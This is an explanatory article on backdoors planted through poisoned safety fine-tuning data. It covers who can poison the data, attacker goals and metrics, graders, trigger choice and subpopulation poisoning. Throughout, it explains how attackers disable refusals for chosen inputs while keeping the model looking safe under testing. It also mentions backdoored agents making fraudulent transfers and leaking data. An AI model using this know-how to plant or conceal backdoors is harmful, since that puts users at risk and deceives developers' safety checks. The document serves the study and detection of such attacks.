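# Stealthy backdoors in safety fine-tuning: targeted harm, generalisation and preserved refusals

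## Safety fine-tuning, refusals and backdoors

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only when the input has a feature the attacker chose, called the trigger, such as a phrase, topic or context. Safety fine-tuning, which follows pretraining, teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. An attacker who corrupts this stage can try to switch off refusals for chosen inputs and leave them working everywhere else, so that the model's owner sees nothing wrong. Researchers have built many backdoored models of this kind to study them.

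### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents, much of it from the public web. They do this by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model gains a great deal of knowledge this way, but no policy for using it. If a prompt asks how to build a bomb, a pretrained model continues the text as similar texts tend to continue, which may be with an answer, another question or an argument between forum users.

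Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write requests paired with good responses, and training continues on these pairs, which makes each response more probable given its request. Some pairs join a harmful request to a refusal. Others join a harmless request to a helpful answer, and developers need plenty of those because a model trained only on refusals would start refusing harmless requests too, such as requests for recipes. With enough pairs, the model learns to refuse harmful requests that were not in the training data.

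Preference training relies on judging an answer being easier than writing one. The model produces two answers to the same request, and an annotator picks the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. If annotators consistently prefer a polite refusal over a bomb recipe, refusals earn higher scores and become more common. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

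Much of this labour comes from contractors. A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows one of them at Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. She joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and long checklists for judging answers, which other workers then reviewed. Managers on that project called the customer only "the client", so she never learned whose model she was training. She later rated conversations between a chatbot and its users. Her tasks concerned ordinary helpfulness, but contractors in similar workplaces can also produce examples of refusals.

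### Poisoning the examples

Data poisoning means changing part of a model's training data to change its behaviour, and it can produce a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They continued training a partly trained open model on a mixture of ordinary text and poisoned samples that taught it to switch from English to German at a certain cue. Afterwards the model switched almost every time the cue appeared, and otherwise carried on in English.

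Ordinary training is enough to create this backdoor. Training reduces the model's prediction error on clean and poisoned examples alike, and the model can fit both by making the language depend on the cue. The clean examples help the attacker because they teach the model what to do when the cue is absent. To make the backdoor harmful, the attacker replaces English with refusal and German with compliance. Souly and colleagues also did this, using a safety fine-tuning set in which some harmful requests were paired with refusals and others, which contained the trigger, were paired with harmful answers.

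A backdoor's trigger can be the length of the input rather than a particular phrase. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes an attack in which researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo made a model misbehave once a conversation grew long enough, though no single word in it was unusual.

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish backdoors from safety alignment drift, a more general loss of caution that is easily confused with them. An input condition controls a backdoor's abnormal behaviour, whereas drift changes refusals across a broad range of inputs without a trigger and can result even from harmless fine-tuning data. One attack may produce both effects. Laxer behaviour after fine-tuning therefore does not show that a model has a backdoor, which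 can also exist without making the model laxer on anything a tester would try.

### Who can reach the data

Almost anyone can try to poison pretraining data because, as Anthropic points out, anyone can publish text online that may end up in a training set. Safety fine-tuning datasets are smaller and mostly private, so an attacker needs some form of access to them, and the type of access determines how much of the data they can manipulate.

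A contractor who writes supervised examples controls both the request, including any trigger, and the answer. The contractor does not control the rest of the dataset, the training procedure or any later training, and a reviewer may discard the examples. A saboteur in the position of the Mercor worker would not have known which model she was sabotaging. Souly and colleagues consider it possible that adversaries could infiltrate a contractor, but add that the practicality of this is less well studied than that of poisoning the web. The amount of data needed is probably not the obstacle, since the input-length attack took as few as 90 poisoned examples, although its purpose was to leak confidential text and not to defeat refusals.

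An outsider might also reach the training data by breaking into the contractor. In spring 2026 Mercor confirmed a security breach, which reporters traced to an attack on a widely used open-source library, and Meta reportedly suspended its work with the company, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. Social Media Today's *Meta pauses all contracts with Mercor after breach* raised the possibility that the breach had compromised the integrity of data. The hackers displayed Slack messages, support tickets and videos that were purportedly stolen. Neither article reports that anyone altered a training example.

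A preference annotator has less control. He judges which answer is better, and his judgments affect the model only through the reward model. Some annotators also write the requests, while others, like the Mercor worker in her second job, rate conversations that real users have already had. An annotator who only rates existing conversations cannot insert a phrase of his own. He would have to choose a property that some of them already have, such as their topic, and reward bad answers whenever it appears.

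A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads a dataset, and the provider trains a copy of its model on it. The customer chooses every example but sees only the resulting model's outputs, not its weights. The provider can inspect the dataset and test the resulting model. Souly and colleagues had the customer's level of access when they repeated their experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public interface.

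The publisher of modified open weights has the most freedom, because they can download a released model, change it in private and upload the result. In July 2026 Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, had poisoned a model in about an hour for under $100. She first checked whether fine-tuning could make a model swap one JavaScript coding convention for another against explicit instructions. It could, and ten poisoned examples were then enough to make the model reliably write code with a serious security hole. A publisher can also insert a backdoor without training data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a method in which the researchers directly edited fewer than ten rarely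 active neurons. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call an attack model poisoning if the attacker controls the training procedure and data poisoning if the victim does the training. Results from one setting are weak evidence about the other, because a publisher can keep adjusting until the backdoor works, while a contractor gets one blind attempt.

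The developer might also be the attacker. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) consider a company that builds a bias on some topic into its own model. Earlier work on outside attackers had largely overlooked this case.

### From stop signs to chat models

Fendley and colleagues trace backdoors in deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment on image classifiers. Gu and colleagues digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training images and changed those images' labels, so the trained network misread signs with stickers but read clean signs correctly. The first attacks on language models used the same method, inserting an odd word into a sentence to make a text classifier put it in the wrong category. By 2021, researchers could use a sentence's grammatical form as the trigger, which left no odd word to detect.

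In 2023 researchers turned to backdoors in models that follow instructions. Wan and colleagues poisoned the instruction-tuning data of T5, an early text-to-text model, and needed as few as 100 samples to make it treat phrases of their choosing as negative. Huang and colleagues spread several triggers across different parts of the prompt. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues put backdoors into models already trained to refuse harmful requests, and Rando and Tramèr poisoned the human preference data used to train the reward model. The stakes are higher when a backdoor disables refusals than when it changes a classifier's label, because it gives access to everything the model knows and would otherwise withhold. In 2024 Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiments showed that a backdoor can survive later safety training.

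The models in these experiments are now several generations old. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that poisoned fine-tuning data still installs a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. They also found that the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share of the dataset. Li and colleagues reran a range of published attacks under uniform conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with its size. Weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models were much less effective on recent open ones. An attack's success in 2023 is therefore poor evidence that it would work on any particular model in use today, although it is evidence that such attacks are possible.

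### Whether it has happened

A limited search of news coverage up to late November 2026 found no deployed model publicly known to have carried an attacker's backdoor in its refusals. Criminals do spread malware through model-sharing sites, and headlines often call this a backdoor too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with the code or files around a model, which is ordinary malware that a security scanner can look for, from poisoning, where the model has learned the bad behaviour and holds it in its weights.

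The incidents on record involved malware rather than learned backdoors. In May 2026 a repository on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, imitated an OpenAI release and reached the top of the trending list with about 244,000 downloads, many of them probably fake. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), its loading script fetched a program for stealing passwords. Six months later a security specialist who had examined 3.27 million public repositories reported five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. iXBT's *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) explains that in the campaign he studied most closely, the attackers had attached a Windows program to the end of the model file and rewritten the template that formats each request, so that every answer opened with a command for the user to run.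 The attack did not involve the model's weights. He also released a tool that checks files and templates without running the model, but this kind of check would not detect a learned backdoor.

One claim that comes closer is a report, repeated by the security company Lakera, that a certain phrase removed the safeguards from xAI's Grok 4 model, probably because jailbreak prompts from social media had saturated its training data. The source is a social media post, and even as Lakera describes it, the incident sounds more like contamination than a planned attack.

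Microsoft has not seen anyone use its neuron-editing technique maliciously. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief of Exabeam, says that the research warrants preparation but that its framing "gets ahead of the evidence". His criticism is fair for known attacks, but the lack of reported cases is weak reassurance because victims of a successful backdoor would not know to report it.

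### What the attacker wants

An attacker on safety fine-tuning can have three goals, each of which researchers can turn into a measurable quantity.

- **Targeted harm:** the model complies fully with harmful requests in the targeted subpopulation, meaning the set of inputs on which the attacker wants harm.
- **Generalisation:** the harm extends to requests, and to variants of the trigger, that the poisoned examples never contained.
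- **Preserved refusals:** on all other inputs the model refuses harmful requests as reliably as it would have done without the attack.

The last of these keeps the attacker hidden. Developers test a model by sending it harmful requests and counting refusals. They do not know the trigger, so they test the model almost entirely in its untriggered state. If it no longer refuses in that state, they retrain it or look for the cause, but if it still refuses, they have no reason to investigate. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* makes the general point that a model with this sort of hidden behaviour passes the usual quality and security checks because it behaves normally the rest of the time. The model must also keep answering harmless requests, because users would soon complain if it began refusing ordinary questions.

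How much preserving refusals matters depends on the attacker. A contractor's backdoor has to survive everything the developer does before release. A publisher of modified weights has to satisfy only the people who download them, some of whom will run no safety tests. A fine-tuning customer who wants a compliant model for private use needs refusals only if the provider checks for them.

Generalisation can make a backdoor harder to hide. A backdoor that activates only on one exact phrase, and only for the requests in the poisoned data, is unlikely to show up in a test but is of little use to the attacker. It becomes more useful if it also activates on similar phrases and requests, but then an ordinary tester may trigger it by accident.

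## The three goals and how each is measured

Wider activation can help or hurt an attacker, depending on which inputs the attacker wants to reach. These inputs are the targeted subpopulation, T. T might contain every request that includes a secret phrase, or every request with some natural property, such as an angry tone. Inputs outside T can be harmful or harmless.

### Writing the goals down

Targeted harm is the rate of harmful answers on T. To estimate it, a researcher samples requests from T, collects the poisoned model's answers, and has a judge (a person or another model) mark each one as harmful or not. The judge may give the same mark to a vague paragraph about explosives and a working recipe, so a fuller measure also scores each answer's severity, say from 0 to 1, and averages the scores.

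The measure of preserved refusals compares the share of harmful requests outside T that the model refuses after poisoned training with the share it would have refused after clean training. If clean training would have given 97% and poisoned training gives 96%, the attack has lowered the refusal rate by one percentage point. A tester without the clean model can see the 96% rate but can't measure the drop.

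Generalisation has no single number, because behaviour can extend past the training examples in several directions at once.

Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, wrote the attacker's problem as an optimisation. Their attacker is an annotator who can alter only a small fraction of the preference data, and whose T consists of violent requests joined to expressions of anger. The attacker picks the poisoned examples so as to

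maximise Pr[harmful answer, given an input in T]

while keeping Pr[harmful answer, given a normal input] ≤ γ,

where γ is a small constant. Under this definition the attacker gains nothing by pushing harm on normal inputs further below γ. An earlier formulation by Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, had the attacker maximise specificity, meaning safe behaviour whenever the backdoor is inactive. The version with a threshold is probably closer to what an attacker needs, since a tester will notice only a drop larger than the ordinary differences between one training run and the next.

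Other papers divide the goals differently. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) counts success on unseen harmful requests as part of "effectiveness". It uses "stealthiness" to cover both refusing harmful requests when the trigger is absent and staying useful on harmless tasks. It also adds persistence, which means that the backdoor survives later safety training and defences. A researcher can measure persistence by rerunning the same tests afterwards.

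### Three senses of generalisation

Backdoored behaviour can extend to new harmful requests that carry the same trigger. Rando and Tramèr called their backdoor universal because one secret word should unlock any harmful request. A fair test therefore uses requests absent from the training data, preferably ones that do not resemble it. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, reports success on prompts at increasing distances from the poisoned data. A model that had only memorised its examples would do well on close variants and fail on more distant prompts.

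Behaviour can also extend to other triggers or contexts. Dutta and colleagues built a set of more than 5,000 angry expressions and reserved 560 for testing. They calculated the success rate separately for expressions used in training and for new ones. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures this spread with a narrowness score, which is the rate of a behaviour in its training context minus its average rate in other contexts.

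Finally, training on one kind of harm can produce other kinds. A model trained to give burglary advice might also begin to lie to users or insult them, and emergent misalignment is the extreme case of this. Tests that contain only burglary requests cannot reveal these other harms, no matter how many requests they include.

A model can generalise in one of these senses but not in another. For example, it might answer every harmful request that contains the exact secret phrase but refuse them all if one word of the phrase changes.

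### Inside the target and outside it

Spread inside T serves the attacker. Spread outside T is leakage, which exposes the backdoor to people who were never meant to meet it.

If a model trained on one angry sentence also complies when it meets a different angry sentence, Dutta and colleagues' attacker would count this as a success, because T contains all angry violent requests. The same answer would be a leak for an attacker like the one Rando and Tramèr describe, whose T contains only requests with one secret string. How the second and third goals relate therefore depends on T. With a narrow T, the attacker wants the behaviour to generalise only to new requests with the same trigger, and any spread to other triggers reduces the refusals. With a broad T, of which the poisoned examples cover a small part, the attacker needs the behaviour to spread far beyond those examples but stay within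 T.

The boundary of T may be hard to find when T is defined by a natural property such as anger. Three people checked 470 of the expressions in Dutta and colleagues' collection and judged about 97% of them to be angry. Most of the rest expressed something close to anger, such as frustration or contempt. If the model complies with a frustrated request, evaluators must decide whether T includes frustration before they can tell whether the behaviour has leaked.

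The same holds for kinds of harm. An attacker who wants a model with no limits includes every kind of harmful request in T. An attacker who wants only insecure code would not want the model to start praising dictators, since users would report it.

### Four rates

Researchers mostly report some selection of the following quantities. Souly and colleagues used the first three in their poisoning experiments.

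- **Attack success rate** = triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's behaviour ÷ all triggered test inputs
- **Clean accuracy** = untriggered harmful requests that the model refuses ÷ all untriggered harmful requests in the test
- **Near-trigger accuracy** = inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves as it should ÷ all such inputs
- **False trigger rate** = inputs with a false trigger that produce the attacker's behaviour ÷ all inputs with a false trigger

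If the similar but wrong triggers and the false triggers are the same set, the false trigger rate is simply 1 minus near-trigger accuracy.

Attack success rate leaves out what an unpoisoned model would have done with the same inputs. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, showed how much this can matter with text classifiers, using attacks whose trigger was a style or a grammatical form. On film reviews, rewriting sentences as poetry gave an attack success rate of 93% on a poisoned version of BERT, an early language model. But a version trained on clean data made the "attacker's" error on 79% of the same sentences. Some of the rewritten sentences no longer resembled the training data, and in others the rewriting had changed the sentiment, so that the supposed error was the right answer. Shen and colleagues propose subtracting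 one rate from the other:

attack success rate difference = |rate on the poisoned model − rate on the clean model|

The poetry attack then scores 14 points. An attack through grammatical form, which looked only slightly stronger at 98%, scores 73.

Like these older classifiers, chat models have baselines. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023. One of their graders judged 12 of the answers to be successful attacks, although there had been no attack. The problem is likely to be worst when T is a natural property, because angry or theatrical wording may by itself make a clean model refuse less often.

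Clean accuracy is an average over the test set, and ordinary test sets contain few inputs that resemble the trigger. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (2021), Yang, Lin and colleagues planted a backdoor in a film-review classifier, using a long, neutral sentence as the trigger. Clean accuracy fell only from 93.46% to 93.41%, but three fragments of the sentence, similar to what reviewers often write, set off the backdoor in 94%, 93% and 40% of cases. Members of the public could therefore have set it off by accident, even though testing on a standard set of reviews would not have revealed it. Souly and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their language-switching runs, where near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat and clean accuracy did not.

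Clean accuracy, as defined here, also excludes harmless requests, so a model that refused every request without the trigger would score 100%. The overall rate of harm on normal inputs cannot replace it, because this rate depends on how many of the inputs are harmful. If 5% are harmful and the model complies with half of those, the rate is only 2.5%, even though clean accuracy has fallen to 50%.

An ordinary developer cannot calculate near-trigger accuracy, because it requires knowing the trigger. The result also depends on who chooses the near misses. Changing one letter of a nonsense word and paraphrasing a sentence both produce something "similar", but a model may treat the two quite differently. When T is defined by meaning, a paraphrase may be a member of T rather than a near miss.

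Papers measure false trigger rate in two ways. Yang and colleagues insert fragments of the true trigger into every suitable test input, because a test set may hold too few natural examples, and average the activation rate over several fragments. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), which studies a backdoor that makes AI agents pass on private data, instead sends 5,000 ordinary queries with nothing inserted and reports the share that activates the backdoor. That share is 0.8% to 1.2% for one-word triggers, depending on the model, and 0.1% for triggers of four or five words. The first method measures how easily a near miss activates the backdoor, while the second also reflects how often near misses occur. A fragment that activates the backdoor 93% of the time but appears in one review out of a thousand causes accidental activations in about 0.09% of reviews. At a million queries a day,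 a rate of 0.1% still means a thousand activations, although a small audit could easily find none.

### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. An attacker poisons three models, A, B and C, with harmful requests that contain one fixed phrase about gardening. A tester then sends each model equal numbers of new harmful requests from four groups and records how often it complies.

| Harmful requests with | Model A | Model B | Model C |
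|---|---|---|---|
| the exact phrase | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| another mention of gardening | 4% | 86% | 80% |
| a mention of some other hobby | 2% | 10% | 75% |
| no mention of a hobby | 1% | 2% | 6% |

A is the best attack on all the usual measures when the exact phrase is the trigger. Its attack success rate is 99%. Its clean accuracy on requests that don't mention a hobby is 99%, compared with 98% for B and 94% for C. If other mentions of gardening are used as near misses, near-trigger accuracy is 96% for A, 14% for B and 20% for C.

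Suppose three attackers are choosing among the models, each with a different set of target requests, T. The first wants a private password, so T contains only requests with the exact phrase. The second wants to reach gardeners, however they mention their hobby, and the third wants to reach everyone who mentions any hobby. Each attacker scores each model by its average compliance inside T minus its average compliance outside T.

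| Attacker's T | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| the exact phrase | 97 | 57 | 31 |
| any mention of gardening | 50 | 82 | 42 |
| any mention of a hobby | 34 | 60 | 74 |

Each attacker prefers a different model. For example, the attacker targeting gardeners wanted the 86% in the second row of the first table, but that result is very bad for the attacker with the password.

Subtracting leakage from harm gives a point of each the same weight, which will often be wrong. Model C complies with 6% of harmful requests that mention no hobby, and a developer would probably test such requests most. If the 6% were enough to stop the model's release, the third attacker would do better with B. A publisher of open weights whose users run no safety tests could ignore the 6% and choose C.

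### Deciding what counts as a harmful answer

All these rates depend on a judge. The simplest judge searches each answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the answer as compliance if it finds none.

Nguyen and colleagues compared phrase matching with a language model that graded the answers. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals, but a grader that sees only a request and an answer can make the same mistakes with a backdoor. One jailbreak translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across 50 requests and three small open models, phrase matching counted 144 successes out of 150, while the grading model counted 4. The researchers read a selection of 50 final answers from Vicuna, and 31 just translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps anyone carry it out.

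Phrase matching can instead understate a backdoor's success when the attacker has trained the model to produce a fixed sentence. If the model still produces a slightly reworded version after an attempt to remove the backdoor, a researcher who searches only for the exact sentence will wrongly conclude that the removal worked.

The grading model followed a scheme from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, a paper that shares its first author with the poisoning experiments. The StrongREJECT grader first decides whether the model refused. It then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1:

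score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0, as does an answer that promises to help but contains nothing useful. An answer rated 2 out of 5 on both scales scores 0.25. A model that gave this answer to every triggered request would have an attack success rate of 100% by phrase matching, but an average severity of 0.25.

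Souly, Lu and colleagues checked the StrongREJECT grader by hiring five people to rate 1,361 answers from four models under 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT grader was off by 0.01. Phrase matching also ranked the jailbreaks in, if anything, the opposite order to the human ratings, partly because jailbreaks that got past a model's refusals also tended to make it less capable. A backdoor may reduce capability less, because the attacker can leave the request in plain language, but a model trained on vague harmful answers may well learn to be vague.

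The human ratings covered models from 2023 and early 2024. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison two years later included the newer Qwen3-8B, and the choice of grader still changed the result greatly. The comparison does not show that the grading model was always right, because the study had no human labels for the individual answers and used a different model from the original grader. No method is always stricter. For a jailbreak based on nested fiction, the grading model found 56 successes out of 150, while a classifier that the researchers also tried found none.

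StrongREJECT is a good grader, but Souly and colleagues used a yes-or-no version of it in their poisoning experiments. Their attack success rate therefore measures how often the model complied, not how useful its answers were.

The number of attempts matters as well. Many studies count a request as a success if any one of K answers passes the judge. If each answer has an independent chance p of passing, the chance of at least one success is

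1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 1% for a single attempt and about 60% for 90. More attempts therefore also lower measured clean accuracy. When Llama 2 answered each of 50 plain requests once, Nguyen and colleagues' grading model flagged no harmful answers. When Llama 2 answered each request 100 times, the grading model flagged at least one harmful answer for half the requests. Some of these may be grading mistakes, which also become more likely with more answers. Still, one answer per request is a weak test of whether refusals are intact, and a comparison between a poisoned model and a clean one is fair only if both get the same number of attempts.

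In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which requests the attacker cares about and the conditions of the attack. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and the judges measure those quantities accurately. Comparing three-year survival under one drug with two-year survival under another would fail the first condition, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues analyse only attacks through prompts and say that fine-tuning attacks need a different set-up, but these conditions for comparison apply at least as strongly to backdoors, because the attacker also chooses T. For example, a 95% success rate on one secret phrase and an 80% success rate on unseen angry requests do not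 show that the first attack is stronger.

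## Which inputs count as the targeted subpopulation

An attacker can mark the targeted subpopulation, T, with a secret phrase or a natural property. This choice determines what the attacker must do once the model is in use and who gets hurt. Das and colleagues call a backdoor syntactically triggered when particular words set it off and semantically triggered when the meaning of the input does.

### Secret phrases and natural properties

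A secret phrase has no effect until someone includes it in an input to the finished model. Usually the attacker does this to get help with something the model would otherwise refuse, and the victims are the people he uses the answers against. He could instead publish the phrase or hide it in a document that someone else's assistant will read. If the trigger is a natural property of the input, users supply it without knowing.

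| What marks T | What the attacker does once the model is in use | Who receives the harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| a secret phrase | enters it, or gets someone else to | usually the attacker |
| a topic | nothing | anyone who asks about it |
| a group of users | nothing | members of the group |
| a date | waits | everyone who uses the model afterwards |
| a deployment setting, such as one company's product | nothing | that company's customers |

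When the backdoor switches off refusals, everyone in the last column has made a harmful request. Answers about suicide endanger the users themselves, while answers about explosives endanger other people. The attacker doesn't gain private access to anything in either case, so this kind of backdoor suits someone who wants to spread harm or embarrass the developer.

Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, used one person's voice as the natural property. They fine-tuned speech-recognition models to write a false transcript whenever the actor Judi Dench was speaking, then tested them on real recordings from sessions not used in training. The attack worked on 90% of her recordings with Whisper-medium and 97% with Parakeet, with false positive rates on other speakers of 1.7% and 0%, respectively. In a second version, the compromised model transcribed the target's words but added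 a request for a $5,000 bank transfer. AI agents that received these transcripts in a simulated bank made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. The attacker had no access to the speaker's device and did not need her to say anything unusual.

The attack targeted speech models and did not involve refusals, but it shows how much measured leakage can depend on which inputs outside T a researcher tests. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B had a false positive rate of 0.3% on a collection of audiobook readings that Krčo and colleagues had also used in training. On a benchmark they had not used in training, the rate averaged 26% and varied widely between runs. Whisper-medium never produced the attacker's sentence on that benchmark, but its word error rate there rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, so a backdoor can damage a model's general performance even when it has a false trigger rate of zero.

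The closest evidence on topics concerns biased answers. Das and colleagues ran more than 1,000 evaluations and found that both syntactic and semantic triggers could change a model's attitude to a topic while largely preserving its score on a general knowledge test. Semantic triggers were usually better at making that attitude negative, but neither kind was good at making it positive.

A natural property is riskier for the attacker than a secret phrase because ordinary testers may send inputs from T. If 1% of a developer's harmful test requests concern the chosen topic and the model complies with all of them, the measured refusal rate falls by about one percentage point. The developer may dismiss that as noise, but anyone who breaks down the results by topic will see it.

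### Poisoning a group that already exists

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, defined this kind of attack for classifiers, models that assign each input to a category. The later studies of which groups are easiest to poison also used classifiers. One can treat "refuse" and "comply" as two categories, but none of this work tested refusals, so applying it to refusals is an inference.

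In their account, a subpopulation is a set of inputs that lie close together by some measure of distance. A filter function, F, returns 1 for inputs in the subpopulation and 0 for all others. The attacker can add examples to the training data but cannot see the existing examples or alter any input once the model is in use. He does have a separate sample of similar data. Two quantities measure his success:

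target damage = error rate on T after poisoned training − error rate on T after clean training

collateral damage = error rate outside T after poisoned training − error rate outside T after clean training

The attacker wants high target damage and low collateral damage from few poisoned examples. Jagielski and colleagues do not specify how to weigh the two kinds of damage, so an attacker has to decide how much collateral damage he can tolerate. The attack resembles earlier ones on individual test cases if F selects a single input, and becomes an attack on the model's general accuracy if F selects every input. Between these extremes, collateral damage depends heavily on whether the model can separate the targeted group from similar inputs. If it cannot, errors will spread to those inputs.

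The attacker chose groups either by annotations, such as age and race, or by clustering inputs that produced similar patterns inside a model trained on the attacker's own sample. Clustered groups were nearly always easier to poison than annotated ones. On a small image classifier, clusters based on the last layer gave average target damage of 33 percentage points across the five worst-hit groups, against 19 points for clusters based on raw pixels. Inputs are apparently easier to target as a group when the model represents them similarly than when they only look alike.

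The basic attack added mislabelled members of the group to the training data. The next table gives results for the larger models, in percentage points. Target damage is the average over the five worst-hit clusters. Collateral damage is for attacks that used as many poisoned examples as the group had genuine ones.

| Task | Target damage, as many poisoned as genuine examples | Target damage, twice as many | Collateral damage |
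|---|---|---|---|
| recognising objects in photographs | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| classifying faces by gender | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| judging film reviews | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |

For the faces, the attacks that caused 38.5 points of target damage each needed only about 38 poisoned photographs in a training set of 7,000. But a table of the five worst-hit groups shows results only for well-chosen targets. An attacker with a fixed target could do much less damage, and even one who is free to choose has to predict which groups are vulnerable. Knowledge of the victim model also helped. When the researchers formed clusters with a different kind of network from the victim's, target damage on the photographs was only about 16 points.

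Groups defined by annotations were harder to poison, but it is clearer what they represent. One model used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Poisoning cut its accuracy on Black women who were high school graduates from 91.4% to 76.7%. A developer looking only at average accuracy could easily miss this drop because the group is a small part of the population.

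### An impossibility theorem

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that learners of a certain type cannot defend against some of these attacks. Suppose n training examples fall into k groups that do not overlap. The learner is given the groups and must assign one of two labels to each whole group, so it picks the label that is more common among that group's training examples. The smallest group has at most n/k examples. If the attacker adds a copy of each one with the opposite label, the group contains equal numbers of both labels. The data would be the same if the attacker's labels were the true ones, so the learner has no basis for choosing between them. One more poisoned example would make it pick the attacker's label.

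The bound of n/k is often higher than necessary. With 1,000 examples in five groups it allows 200 poisoned examples, but if the smallest group makes up only 1% of the population, about 20 will very probably be enough. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) later extended the argument from the smallest group to any group, with about twice as many poisoned examples as the group is expected to have in the training data.

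The proof relies on local dependence, which means that the learner's decision about a group depends only on the labels inside that group. Vitaly Feldman had already shown that nearest-neighbour classifiers, mixture models and some linear models have this property, and he conjectured, with some empirical support, that neural networks do too. The theorem also covers only automatic defences, without a human who knows the right answer.

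Whether large language models are locally dependent is an open question, and there are reasons to doubt it for refusals. Safety fine-tuning relies on the opposite property, since developers expect refusals learned on some topics to carry over to topics absent from the training data. Clean examples about poisons may therefore help to protect refusals about explosives. Groups of requests also overlap, as when an angry message concerns a medical topic. Developers can also judge whether an answer is correct without relying on the training labels. Detailed instructions for making a bomb are a wrong answer even if every example in the group contains them, so a reviewer who reads the examples can break the symmetry on which the proof depends. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a carefully annotated validation set might expose an attack, provided its makers know which groups to include.

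Even the study's classifiers did not quite match the theorem. With twice as many poisoned as genuine examples, a fully locally dependent learner would get the whole group wrong, but no group's accuracy fell to zero.

Existing automatic defences nevertheless gave poor protection. TRIM repeatedly discards the training examples that the model fits worst, on the assumption that these are poisoned. If the poisoned examples already determine the model's predictions for a group, the genuine examples fit badly and TRIM discards them instead. It removed the damage completely on one group of faces, but on another the damage rose from 24 to 26 points. A second defence, activation clustering, found every poisoned face in one test, but it also discarded much clean data, removing a quarter of the training set in total. Damage to the target group fell only from 22 to 19 points.

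### Why some groups are easier to poison

*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) measures the difficulty of an attack as the number of poisoned examples needed to make a classifier mislabel at least half of a group, divided by the number of clean training examples. The study used linear classifiers, which separate two categories with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Its data included the same census records and 1,430 artificial datasets.

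The difficulty of the attack varied widely, even between groups with similar descriptions. The attack needed poisoned data equal to 2% of the clean training set for one group of women in clerical jobs, recorded as "unmarried", and 7% for another, recorded as "not in family". The two groups were of similar size, and the clean classifier classified everyone in both correctly.

The best predictor of how hard a group was to poison was what Rose and colleagues call the model loss difference; the group's size and the clean model's accuracy on it were not good predictors. To estimate the difference, they looked for the classifier that best fits the clean data while misclassifying at least half of the group, and calculated how much worse it fits than the clean classifier. If the difference is small, the group is easy to poison. A group on the edge of the data may need only a slight tilt of the dividing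 line, whereas moving the line past a group in the middle also changes the predictions for its neighbours, so the attacker has to add more poison to outweigh the neighbours' clean examples.

This result suggests that, at least for linear classifiers, the groups that are easiest to attack are also among those where an attack is hardest to notice. A small loss difference means that some model can be wrong about the group and still perform almost normally on the data as a whole.

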